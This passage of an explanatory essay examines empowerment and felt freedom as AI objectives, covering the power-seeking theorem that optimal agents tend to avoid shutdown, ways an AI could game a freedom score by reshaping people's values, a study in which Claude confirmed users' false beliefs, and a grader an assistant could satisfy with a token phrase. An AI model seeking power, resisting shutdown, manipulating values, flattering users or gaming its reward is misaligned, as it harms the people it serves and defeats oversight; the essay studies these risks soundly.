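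Cannell's second argument for the claim is based on uncertainty. Human values drift, and errors in any model of them grow over time. He thinks an assistant that handled this uncertainty correctly would treat all possible future values as about equally likely, and that maximising empowerment is equivalent to doing well on average across them. He says this holds for a wide class of values but accepts exceptions, such as a person who wants to die.

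### A formal definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, provide the formal result closest to Cannell's claim. They wanted to know whether highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power or whether people only expect this because they imagine AI systems to be like humans. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with a quantity called POWER:

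POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R is a possible reward function, which stands for a goal, and V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect under that goal, starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The weights on later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front divides by this sum to give an average reward per step.

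Suppose the rewards for different states are independent and identically distributed, each a random number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can go to either of two states and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With *n* such states, its POWER is n/(n + 1). If there are two states but the agent must leave the second immediately after each visit, its POWER is below 2/3, because it can collect a high reward there only on every other step.

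Extra options affect POWER and empowerment differently. Going from one career to eight raises POWER from 1/2 to 8/9, or by about 0.39. Going from fifty cans of Coke to five hundred raises it by less than 0.02, even if every can has its own random value. Empowerment rises slightly more for the cans than for the careers. Unreliability also reduces POWER less than it reduces empowerment. If a person picks the better of two lifts and that lift comes nine times in ten, their POWER is about 0.63, compared with 0.67 if it always comes and 0.5 if the button calls a lift at random. A 10% failure rate removes a fifth of the benefit of control as measured by POWER, but almost half of the empowerment.

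Turner and colleagues point to cases where POWER gives intuitive answers and empowerment doesn't. A theorem about POWER therefore may not hold for empowerment, the quantity Cannell wants an AGI to maximise, although the two agree in simple cases where each option reliably leads to a different outcome.

### Why most goals favour the branch with more options

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be shut down, a shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem with a symmetry argument.

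Suppose a woman can either renew her lease on a boatyard or take a place on a training course. The boatyard leads only to building boats (A), while the course lets her choose between nursing (B), teaching (C) and electrical work (D). She can't do both, both offers expire today, and her assistant has to reply for her without knowing what she wants.

There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes from best to worst. Boatbuilding comes first in 6 of them, and one of the three jobs comes first in the other 18. If the values of the outcomes are independent and identically distributed, each ranking is equally likely, so the best outcome lies on the second branch three times in four.

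The count follows from symmetry. If a ranking puts boatbuilding first, swapping it with nursing, with teaching or with electrical work gives a new ranking that favours the course. So for every ranking that favours the boatyard, there are three that favour the course.

Under the general theorem, if one branch contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the other, the larger branch is optimal for more reward functions than the smaller one. Turner and colleagues show that this structure is common in environments where someone can shut the agent down, because shutdown leaves a single outcome while continuing to run leaves many. They prove the result for optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, and they expect later work to extend it to the policies that real systems learn.

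The tendency also depends on the planning horizon. Suppose that the course lasts one step, that the experience of taking it has a random value too, and that all the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The course is then the better choice with probability

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

When γ is 0, only the next step counts and the probability is 50%. It rises to 72.5% when γ is 0.9 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1. It can't exceed 75% because, however patient she is, there is a one in four chance that she would rather build boats. If the course led to 99 jobs instead of three, the limit would be 99%. Cannell's claim is therefore close to true when one branch leads to far more options than the other, but patience alone doesn't make it true.

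Even people who should take the course share a plan only until they finish it and have to pick a job. Cannell agrees that agents with different goals start with similar plans and diverge later. An assistant that maximises power can help with the shared part, and then needs to let the person choose.

Many choices also affect POWER less when the agent is patient. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. This limit shrinks to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. An assistant's choices therefore affect a patient person's POWER mainly when they are hard to undo, which is also when a wrong guess about what the person wants does the most harm.

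### From most goals to one person's goals

Suppose the woman values boatbuilding at 1 and each of the three jobs at 0. An assistant that maximises POWER with independent random values accepts the place on the course, and she ends up with 0 instead of 1. If the assistant could have kept both offers open, she would have had four options and lost nothing. More options harm her only because she has to give up A to get them, but people with limited time and money often have to make such choices.

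The figure of three in four comes from counting possible rankings, but people's actual rankings could be distributed quite differently. If 60% of people who lease boatyards want to build boats, accepting the course is wrong for 60% of them. The figure also assumes that the values of the outcomes are independent. If B, C and D were the same nursing job in three similar hospitals, their values would be almost equal, and the chance that the best outcome lies on the second branch would fall to about one half.

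Random values also describe human values badly because they make a broken leg as likely as a holiday to be the best thing that could happen to someone. Cannell's appeal to uncertainty supports treating all values as equally likely only if the assistant knows nothing about what people will want. It does know something, since people in a hundred years will almost certainly still dislike pain, and it should not ignore information that is so easy to get.

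POWER also assumes that the agent then makes the best possible choices. With random values, the course is worth 3/4 on average because the woman will pick the best of the three jobs. If she picked one at random, the average would be 1/2, the same as for the boatyard. If she picked the best job half the time and chose at random otherwise, the average would be 5/8. Extra options are worth less to someone who chooses badly, and the formula ignores the time and worry involved in choosing.

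Cannell gives an extreme example in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. You could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency by typing a fairly short sequence of characters. A formula that counts every sequence you could physically type treats that money as practically yours, although you have no way of finding the right one. He concludes that a sensible estimate of empowerment needs a realistic model of what an agent can work out. An assistant would therefore have to know how well a person plans, as well as what they can physically do.

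A good average also doesn't guarantee that any particular person benefits. If an assistant made a hundred choices like this one for someone, and the person's values were drawn at random each time, the person would end up with a total of about 75 instead of 50. But the woman's values stay the same from one choice to the next. An assistant that gives up the lease may also sell her tools to pay for a more flexible qualification, and both decisions harm her because she wants to build boats.

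The argument is still useful in a limited form. When an assistant knows almost nothing about a person, the course of action that keeps many more distinct possibilities open is usually the better choice. This no longer holds once the person states a specific goal, such as building boats.

### Do human values come from empowerment?

Cannell makes a separate claim about where human values come from. If it is true, more empowerment would give people much of what they want for its own sake, as well as the means to get other things.

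Evolution selects for reproduction, but Cannell calculates that about 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms pass between a person being born and having children. No brain could plan that far ahead in detail, so evolution had to favour brains that pursued a nearer target. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he adopts Salge and colleagues' behavioural empowerment hypothesis, that evolved organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. He thinks this explains curiosity, the pursuit of status and much of what people enjoy, and that video games are fun because they offer concentrated empowerment. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and the related mechanisms of empathy, love and altruism, which cover much of what people say matters most to them.

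*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people seek empowerment when nobody rewards them for it. The study used data from *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine two elements at a time to discover others, up to a total of 720. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce an element. The data covered 29,493 players, who had tried about 4.7 million combinations.

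The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can lead to. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 others, while combining life with space makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO. This measure is simpler than the channel capacity that Klyubin and colleagues defined.

Players tended to choose combinations with higher expected empowerment. In a statistical model of their choices, empowerment had a coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements they had used less often. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making an empowering element (0.41), but less likely to do so after a combination merely succeeded (−0.31).

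Players might favour these combinations only because they are likely to work. To check this, Brändle and colleagues compared each successful choice with another that would also have succeeded, and each failed choice with another that would also have failed. Empowerment still predicted the players' choices, but its coefficient was only 0.08. A good part of the original effect may therefore have been a preference for combinations that work, although the coefficients are not strictly comparable because the two analyses calculated empowerment differently.

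The researchers then built two smaller versions of the game, in which the same combinations worked, and paid people for each new element. One version, played by 97 people, had ordinary names and pictures. The other, played by 98 people, had meaningless names and scrambled pictures. Empowerment had a positive effect in the first version (0.30) and none in the second (−0.05), so people seem to seek empowering options only when they can recognise them.

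This is good evidence that people consider future possibilities when they explore, but weaker evidence that empowerment is what they ultimately want, because the goal of *Little Alchemy 2* is to make new elements. A player who only wants to fill their collection has the same reason to make a human as one who enjoys having options. Brändle and colleagues also say that players may have had their own goals, such as making a solar cell, a possibility their analysis didn't test.

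In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) used a richer game, *Crafter*, in which players gather food, make tools and fight monsters. Twenty-six children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes with no objective or score. The children averaged more than 1,300 actions each, and the adults more than 2,700. The researchers compared people's progress in the game with three measures of their play: the variety of situations they reached (entropy), how much they tried actions they had rarely tried before (information gain), and empowerment.

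Adults who progressed further scored higher on entropy, information gain and empowerment. Children's overall progress was related to entropy and empowerment but not to information gain. The study's preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), had reported that only entropy and empowerment were consistently related to people's progress. Empowerment therefore stands out less in the published results for adults than it did in the preprint.

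The correlation with progress doesn't show that players were trying to gain empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues estimated each player's empowerment from what happened when that player acted, treated the effects of untried actions as unpredictable, and added up the results over all situations. A player who reaches more situations and tries more actions in them will tend to get a higher total, whatever their motive.

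The researchers also trained artificial agents, and those rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations had higher empowerment than the children by the end. An agent that is only curious can therefore become empowered as a side effect. The researchers didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, because that would have taken too much computation at that scale. They also caution that they had few participants and that their measures depend on how they described the game's states.

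Neither study tested what people value outside a game, and even within games people don't always want more power. *I’m the leader and I’m going to save the world* (Vornhagen, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found that players often disliked feeling disempowered but sometimes appreciated it for what it added to the story.

### Fun and friendship as ends in themselves

Byrnes points out that the claim that human drives come from empowerment could mean two things. People might be born wanting empowerment and learn that status and fun are ways to get it. Or they might be born wanting status and fun, because ancestors who wanted these things became more empowered and had more descendants. Byrnes accepts the second but rejects the first, because children and animals act out of curiosity or for fun long before they could know that doing so will be useful.

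On the second account, the reason a desire evolved is different from what the person desires. A child who plays tag may become a better runner, but the child wants to play tag. Byrnes concludes that an AGI with empowerment as its objective would pursue different things for people than they want for themselves. In his reply, Cannell mostly accepts this account. He describes a hierarchy in which evolution arrived at empowerment as a means to reproduction, and at curiosity and fun as means to empowerment. But he thinks people also learn directly that some things, such as money, are useful.

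They disagree more sharply about the values that depart from empowerment. Cannell expects these values to drift, so he thinks little is lost if an AGI leaves them out. Byrnes answers that these values determine what the future contains. Paperclip factories, matter arranged to produce nothing but pleasure, and a varied society of people all need energy and materials, so a drive for power doesn't favour one of them over the others. He accepts that values may drift, but he wants later values to grow out of present ones rather than have present ones deleted or new ones picked at random.

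Cannell replies that evolution also had a simple objective, reproduction, and produced people with complicated values. He expects something similar in a post-biological future, where intelligent beings with different goals would still seek empowerment and would form a varied, cosmopolitan society. He thinks nearly all the values that depart from empowerment concern sex, which could survive as a kind of fun.

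The comparison with evolution shows that a simple objective can produce complicated values, but it gives little reason to expect those values to be the ones people have now. Evolution produced rough shortcuts such as fun and friendship because it couldn't build animals that calculated their long-term interests. A very capable AGI could find better ways to empower people. Byrnes imagines a world where nobody feels friendship any more and a system of contracts coordinates people better than trust does. The people in it might be more empowered, but he would still think they had lost something valuable.

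Cannell's solution is to have the AGI learn people's short-term values directly, which he thinks are much easier to model, and use empowerment only for the long term. This is why his title includes the word "almost". His example of something people want for immediate pleasure is an expensive meal eaten alone. But he sees spending money on an evening with friends as mostly trading financial power for social power.

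The two positions disagree about that treatment of friendship. If friends matter only for the influence and support they provide, an AGI that maximises empowerment will protect friendship until it finds a better substitute. If people want friends for their own sake, and for life, friendship is a long-term value that the AGI would also have to learn.

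## Does feeling free show that a person's values are being fulfilled?

Cannell's AGI would work out for itself how much power people have, and it would overlook any value friendship has beyond being a source of power. Glisic's *Freedom Is All We Need*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2023, instead proposes that people report how free they feel and that superintelligent AI systems try to increase the freedom they report. If someone cares about friendship for its own sake, losing it should make them feel less free, even if their friends were never useful to them.

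Glisic isn't a professional AI safety researcher, and he says his idea may be fatally flawed. It is still worth examining because a single self-reported number would be a convenient proxy for everything people care about.

### The conjecture

Glisic defines freedom as the extent to which a person can exercise their values. This definition is about ability, so he needs a further claim to connect it to feelings. In his Freedom-Integrates-Values Conjecture, he proposes that people feel free when they can exercise their values, and that the more able they are to do so, the freer they are likely to feel. The conjecture could be false even if we accept the definition.

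Glisic's argument for this starts from the times when people feel restricted. He thinks an obstacle makes people feel restricted only if it blocks something that is physically possible and that they want to do, which is why neither gravity nor the law against robbery bothers him. People also feel less free when someone does something to them that they didn't want. In both cases the feeling depends on what the person wants, and Glisic thinks wants come from values, including values the person couldn't name.

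He compares felt freedom to an integral that adds up a person's values and gives the important ones more weight. For a short list of values, we could write this as a weighted average:

F = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here wᵢ is the share of importance the person gives to value *i*, and the shares add up to 1. aᵢ is how far the person can exercise that value, from 0 to 1. Suppose a singer gives 60% of the importance to performing and 40% to her family. She rarely gets to perform (0.25) but sees her family as much as she likes (1). Her felt freedom is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55.

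Glisic claims that felt freedom is the best approximation we have of the sum of a person's values, though not a perfect one. People could also update their reports of how free they feel as their values change. But he doesn't compare felt freedom with obvious alternatives, such as life satisfaction, so his claim that it is the best approximation remains untested.

### The freedom score

Under Glisic's proposal, each person has a freedom score between 0 and 1, and the AI maximises the total. The scores could come from a regular vote in which everyone rates how free they feel from 1 to 10. People might also list their values and divide 100 points among them.

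The AI would use this information to learn what each person values, and would correct for people's biases as it learned more. The AI would still have to learn values, but the proposal adds a check on the result. An AI that pursues its own estimate of the singer's values may never find out that the estimate is wrong, whereas under Glisic's proposal the singer's score should fail to rise if it is.

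Everyone's score counts, including children's. Older people's scores count for more, up to an age at which the weight levels off, because Glisic wants to give some extra influence to experience without letting the old rule everyone else. He also places four restrictions on the AI:

- *Voting.* The AI must not discourage people from voting, and it should prevent coercion and bribery. Anyone who doesn't vote, or who votes under coercion, might count as zero.
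- *Means.* The AI must not do certain things, such as harming people or separating loved ones without their consent, however much they would raise the total.
- *Honesty.* The AI must answer questions truthfully, although people may choose not to ask.
- *Losses.* The AI should avoid lowering anyone's score. If it can't, other people must gain several times what that person loses.

Scoring non-voters as zero removes one incentive for the AI to cheat. If the AI averaged only the votes it received, it could raise the average by keeping miserable people from voting. With the zero, even a very low vote is better than none. But the AI then loses a whole person's score when a hermit doesn't want to vote, which gives it a strong reason to pester him.

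Glisic also sees that an AI could raise the total by increasing the population. He would therefore adjust for population size, so that a population 50% larger needs a total 50% higher to count as equally good. This turns the total into an average, and Glisic himself points out that letting someone with a low score die of a curable illness would raise the average.

Suppose nine people score 0.6 and a tenth, who is ill, scores 0.3. The total is 5.7 and the average is 0.57. If the tenth person dies, the total falls to 5.4 but the average rises to 0.60. An AI that maximised the plain total would try to cure this person, while one that maximised the adjusted total would score higher by letting them die. The ban on harming people might not prevent this, because leaving an illness untreated may not count as harm. The designer could adjust for births but not for deaths, or rely on a separate duty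 to save lives.

Mistakes like this would be serious because Glisic wants all superintelligent AI systems to share one objective and to prevent the creation of any system with a different one. He thinks AI systems with conflicting objectives would have reason to turn on humanity quickly, before their rivals grew stronger. In his view, people therefore have only one attempt to get the objective right.

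### Readers' objections

One reader of *Freedom Is All We Need* suspected that people asked how free they feel may instead report how satisfied they are. Glisic agreed and added that words change meaning, as "liberal" has over the past hundred years. If the reader is right, the AI would end up maximising satisfaction, which nobody chose as its objective.

The same reader asked whether someone who wants something on Monday and wants to be rid of its consequences on Tuesday should get more of the AI's resources than a neighbour who stays content. Glisic replied that the AI would put its effort where it got the best return, so fickle people would get less help, and he thought that was right. But the same reasoning applies to people who aren't fickle. Someone with a severe disability may need a great deal of help to go from 3 to 4, while a healthy neighbour could go from 7 to 8 with very little.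 An AI that maximised the total would help the neighbour first.

The reader also suggested that an AI with perfect surveillance could let people do whatever they wanted and step in just before anyone got hurt. Glisic answered that perfect surveillance would make him feel less free, so the AI would give him more privacy, and give more security to people who preferred that. This is a strength of the proposal, because no designer has to decide for everyone how much privacy to trade for safety. But it only works if people know when the AI is watching them, since secret surveillance wouldn't make anyone feel less free.

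Another reader called freedom an empty bag because everyone decides for themselves what it is, and mentioned a Kenyan sect whose members had starved themselves to death. Glisic sees an advantage in people not having to agree on their values. But someone who joined such a sect out of conviction might have reported a high score until shortly before they died.

### Wanting less

Because felt freedom depends on what people want, they can also gain it by wanting less. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this a retreat to an inner citadel. A prisoner who stops wanting to leave his cell no longer feels restricted by the locked door. In Glisic's terms, leaving is still physically possible in the relevant sense, but the prisoner no longer desires it, so he might rate his freedom nine out of ten. Berlin objected that if this were freedom, a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want only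 what he allowed.

Philosophers call wishes that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances "adaptive preferences". The political theorist Jon Elster studied cases where people don't choose this change, using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Sen worried about adaptive preferences in people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time. They may learn to hope only for what they can realistically get, and then report more contentment than their situation warrants.

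If an AI is scored on how free people say they feel, and the score has an upper limit, it can have little reason to help people who have grown used to confinement. A woman whose family has never let her work, and who has stopped thinking about it, might report a 9 out of 10, so the AI can gain at most one point by helping her. Her sister, who is equally confined but furious about it, might report a 2, so helping her looks like a much better use of the AI's time. If the AI showed the first woman what she was missing, her score would probably fall before it rose.

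Not every adaptation is a loss, however. A footballer who injures his knee and comes to love coaching hasn't deceived himself. Some philosophers have thought it good for a society to shape its members' desires. *Hegel*, a review of Peter Singer's introduction to the philosopher, describes Hegel's ideal of a community so united in its values that most members never think of pursuing their own interests. Hegel thought such a community would resolve the conflict between morality and self-interest. Its members and the subjects of Berlin's tyrant might all report a 10.

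To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how people came to have their wishes, and whether they would approve of how they got them if they understood it. The footballer knows about his knee and is glad he found coaching, but the fox would be embarrassed to learn how its wishes changed.

### Feeling restricted while things go well

The conjecture can also fail in the other direction. Suppose a man who wants to stop gambling asks every casino in town to ban him, and one night a doorman turns him away. He badly wants to gamble and could if the doorman let him in, so he feels restricted, even though the ban protects what he cares about most.

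Glisic could reply that values are deeper than cravings and that an occasional vote would average out the man's Friday nights. This is a reasonable defence of the score, but it weakens the argument for the conjecture, which starts from the idea that a feeling of restriction comes from a person's values. Some of these feelings also last much longer than an evening. The mother of a newborn may feel trapped for months even though she is living the life she wanted.

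The condition that an act must be possible means that a new invention can make someone feel less free. If a company started selling levitation at a price Glisic couldn't afford, he could still do everything he could do before, but levitation would now be possible, and he would feel restricted if he wanted it. Useful inventions usually reach some people before others, so an AI that maximised felt freedom would have a reason to delay them or keep them secret until everyone could have them.

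People can also act on a value without having it fulfilled. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who use AI assistants, gives the example of someone who values deep and lasting friendships and consistently puts effort into them. This person may still have few close friends if other people have different priorities or live too far away. By Glisic's definition they are free to the extent that they can act on the value, and they might well feel free, even though they don't have the friendships they value.

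### How an AI could raise the score

The singer's score was 0.55, with most of the shortfall coming from her stalled career. An AI that wanted to raise it could find her more concerts. If this doubled her ability to perform, from 0.25 to 0.5, her score would rise to 0.70. Or the AI could persuade her to care less about performing. If she moved 40 of her 100 points from performing to her family, her score would be

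0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.85

This is a bigger improvement than the concerts, and she still hardly ever sings in public.

For any two values, moving a share *d* of the weight to the one the person can exercise more raises the score by *d* times the difference in how far they can exercise each. For the singer, the gain is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. The gain is therefore largest when the AI talks people out of the values they are least able to act on, which are the ones they most need help with.

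Glisic discusses two other kinds of manipulation. The AI could make people feel freer than they are, through persuasion, drugs or brain implants. It could also tamper with the votes without changing people's feelings. In the first case, an inspector could find a mismatch between people's feelings and their actual situation, and in the second, between their feelings and the votes.

Changing what someone wants creates no such mismatch. The singer feels freer, reports it accurately, and can do most of what she now wants. Her new score also satisfies Glisic's definition of freedom.

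### Would an honesty rule prevent this?

Glisic includes the honesty rule largely to stop an AI from secretly putting people in a simulation, drugging them or giving them implants. People could ask whether any of this was happening, the AI would have to tell them, and their scores would fall. An AI that expected the question would have a reason not to do any of these things.

How well this works depends on whether people ask. Suppose a secret drug would raise someone's score from 0.5 to 0.9, and learning about it would cut the score to 0.1. The AI gains 0.4 if the person never asks and loses 0.4 if they do, so the rule deters it only when the person is more likely than not to ask. An easy improvement is to ask the AI at every vote whether it has influenced the voter's feelings in ways the voter doesn't know about, so the AI could be sure of being found out.

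The rule gives the singer much less protection. If she asks whether the AI encouraged her to care less about performing, it can truthfully answer yes. She will judge that answer by the values she has now, and may be grateful. The AI could also have encouraged her without lying, by choosing true things to mention, such as how few singers make a living and how quickly her children are growing up.

A stronger rule would let the singer decide in advance which kinds of influence she accepts. This would protect her from a change she would have rejected, but if her earlier wishes always prevailed, no one could ever talk her out of a bad idea. Cannell's worry about locking in people's present values would also apply.

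Designers could instead add the manipulation of values to Glisic's list of prohibited actions. They would then have to define manipulation, since almost any long conversation slightly changes what a person cares about. Glisic concedes that rules about honesty and means are hard to encode and that an AI might find ways around them. A rule against manipulation would need an account of which changes are good for people, which the freedom score was meant to make unnecessary.

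### What surveys can tell us

The objections so far concern what could happen, but Glisic's conjecture also implies that, in ordinary life, people who feel freer should generally be closer to living by their values. Nobody can measure this directly, but researchers have compared felt freedom with happiness.

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries how much free choice and control they feel they have over their lives. In *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness*, Inglehart, Foa and Peterson (2008) analysed surveys from 1981 to 2007 and found that happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. Their regressions, which estimate how one thing varies with others, suggested that happiness depends heavily on how much freedom of choice people have in their society.

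The archive entry *Correlational findings*, in the World Database of Happiness, reports that the study's respondents were about 72,000 adults, interviewed face to face. Each country had taken part in at least two surveys ten or more years apart. The researchers gave longer series more weight, so a country with 26 years of data counted for 2.6 times as much as one with ten. A second entry in the database records that one of the study's measures of happiness was how satisfied people were with their lives as a whole, from 1 to 10.

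Although the data cover 72,000 people, a comparison of changes between countries has only 52 cases, one for each country. It also can't show that the people who came to feel freer were the ones who became happier. A government might give young people more choice about whom to marry and give old people better pensions. The national averages for felt freedom and happiness would then both rise, even though the young had become freer and the old had become happier.

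The relationship seems to be stronger in some societies than in others. Inglehart thought that free choice affects happiness most in economically secure societies, and that in very poor ones happiness is more closely tied to religion, national pride and group solidarity. If he is right, how free people feel is a worse guide to what they care about in some of the places where they most need help.

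A related feeling is autonomy, which self-determination theory in psychology treats as a basic human need and defines as experiencing your actions as your own. A nun who follows strict rules because she believes in them can therefore have plenty of autonomy. This definition is closer to Glisic's idea of exercising one's values than a count of options would be. People who report more autonomy generally report greater well-being, but most of this research also relies on self-reports.

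Comparing one self-report with another has several weaknesses. A cheerful person may rate both their freedom and their satisfaction highly. If mood accounted for half of the variation in each answer, and the other halves were unrelated, the answers would have a correlation of 0.5 even if freedom had no effect on satisfaction. Some people also tend to choose high ratings on any scale, and some would rather not tell an interviewer that they have no control over their lives.

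Happiness could also make people feel freer, because happy people may notice the choices they have. Inglehart had earlier argued that happy populations help democracies last, which would make happiness partly a cause of political freedom.

Adaptive preferences also affect both answers. Someone who has learned to want very little may report feeling both very satisfied and very free, which would strengthen the correlation. To test Glisic's conjecture, researchers would need independent evidence of what people value, such as what they choose after seeing a wider range of lives.

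Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that felt freedom is safe to maximise. The countries in these surveys became freer or less free through elections, economic growth and changes in custom. None of them had an AI trying to raise the survey answers, so the surveys can't show whether the correlation would break down if one did, as Goodhart's law suggests it could.

### How people rate conversations that weaken their judgement

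Developers already train some widely used AI systems partly on users' ratings. These ratings measure approval rather than how free people feel, but they raise the same question of whether people's reports reveal when an AI is working against their values.

Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which develops Claude. They say an assistant disempowers someone if it makes the person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentically their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Under this definition, unlike that of Klyubin and colleagues, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values counts as empowered, however few outcomes he can bring about.

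A conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether the conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

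Anthropic estimates in its summary of the study that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

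In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies were following them, told them their partners were narcissists, or wrote their romantic messages word for word. Users mostly asked for this. The researchers found that Claude rarely invented things outright and most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared each group's share of thumbs up with the share across all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

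| What the assistant might distort | Ratings when the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings when there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

People therefore tended to like these conversations at the time. Their ratings fell when they later regretted a message or a judgement, but people who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings. In the December sample, people with these false beliefs had ended relationships, lost money and confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

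The method used to identify these cases partly explains the fall in ratings. Regret was one of the main signs that a value judgement or action had been distorted, and people who express regret will naturally give lower ratings. The method would miss someone who sent a message that didn't reflect their values and never realised it. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and the users who leave ratings may not be typical. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

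Sharma and colleagues consider that people may simply like to defer. Someone tired of making decisions may sincerely want an assistant to make them, and the researchers don't regard deference as harmful in itself. A thumbs up from this person could accurately show that the assistant had served their values. The study can't distinguish such people from those who would object if they saw what was happening.

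The timing of the vote seems to matter for Glisic's proposal. A question at the end of each conversation would miss the regret people feel after sending the message, while a question a month later might catch it. But waiting wouldn't help with false beliefs that people never recognise as false.

An honesty rule would help with some of these beliefs. Users who feared they were being followed often asked Claude whether they were crazy, and a truthful assistant would at least have said that it saw no good evidence of a plot. The rule would do less for someone who asks for a breakup message and gets a well-written one that isn't what they would have said, because the assistant can write it without saying anything false.

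Ratings matter more if developers use them in training. Developers often train a *preference model*, which predicts which of several responses people would prefer, and reward the assistant for responses the model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. One version of Claude wrote 3,600 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and the researchers kept the 360 that seemed most likely to produce them. They had another version answer each prompt 32 times, and checked how the selected answers changed as the preference model picked the best from larger and larger groups.

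Stronger selection didn't substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering replies. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, since a preference model that simply copied those ratings might have favoured such replies. However, the prompts were artificial, and picking the best of 32 answers applies only mild pressure compared with a full training run.

The researchers suggest building preference models that reward responses that support people's empowerment. But in their own experiment, the AI used to grade replies sometimes classed two replies with identical advice differently because one ended with a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained using that grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

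## What happened when assistants were trained to empower people?

Researchers have trained assistants using several formal measures of what a person can do. The experiments before 2025 were early demonstrations in small games, usually with a program playing the person. A 2025 experiment with coding assistants is closer to everyday use, but its training method follows the definition of empowerment less closely.

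### Moving blocks on a grid

Du and colleagues began with a simulated person who walked straight towards a goal on a grid until heavy blocks got in the way. The assistant could slide each block into an adjacent empty square. It could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it chose moves that increased the person's estimated empowerment.

For comparison, other assistants tried to work out the person's goal from their steps. Some considered only two possible goals, and others considered every square. Another assistant was given the goal from the start, to show the best possible result. Each assistant had 100 trials with the person trapped in a corner behind two blocks, and 100 with the person in the centre and a block on each side. The average step counts exclude failed trials.

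| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it, with every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
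| Maximises the variance estimate | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

When the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals, inferring the goal was as reliable as maximising empowerment and, in the centre, almost twice as fast. With a wrong or very long list, inferring the goal failed in up to half of the trials.

In the failed trials, the assistant pushed a block onto the person's real goal, and the person stopped beside the block and waited. Standing still gave the assistant no new evidence about where the person wanted to go, so it never corrected its mistake, and the trial ended after 1,000 steps. Du and colleagues point out that an assistant maximising empowerment would have moved the block, and they suggest combining the two methods.

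A real person would probably have pointed at the block, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how often goal inference would fail with people. But the trials show that a wrong guess can keep the assistant from getting the evidence that would correct it.

### Landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues ran a test with real people on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side engines to land between two flags. Most people find it very hard. In this version, an AI copilot shared the controls and replaced the player's command when it predicted that a different one would work much better. The copilot had no data on the flags' location, but it had a record of the player's last 20 commands.

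The researchers trained two copilots, both rewarded for landing in the right place. One also received a small empowerment bonus, based on the variance of the lander's final position in ten random continuations of the flight. The experiment therefore tested whether empowerment helps when added to a task reward, not whether it can replace that reward.

The copilots first flew with flawed simulated pilots. For a pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time, the bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. This pilot landed successfully 11.6% of the time with no copilot, so the copilot without the bonus made things slightly worse. For a pilot that steered left and right but never fired the main engine, the bonus raised landings from 2.8% to 10.8%. The bonus made almost no difference for a pilot that kept repeating old commands (37.3% with the bonus, 38.4% without).

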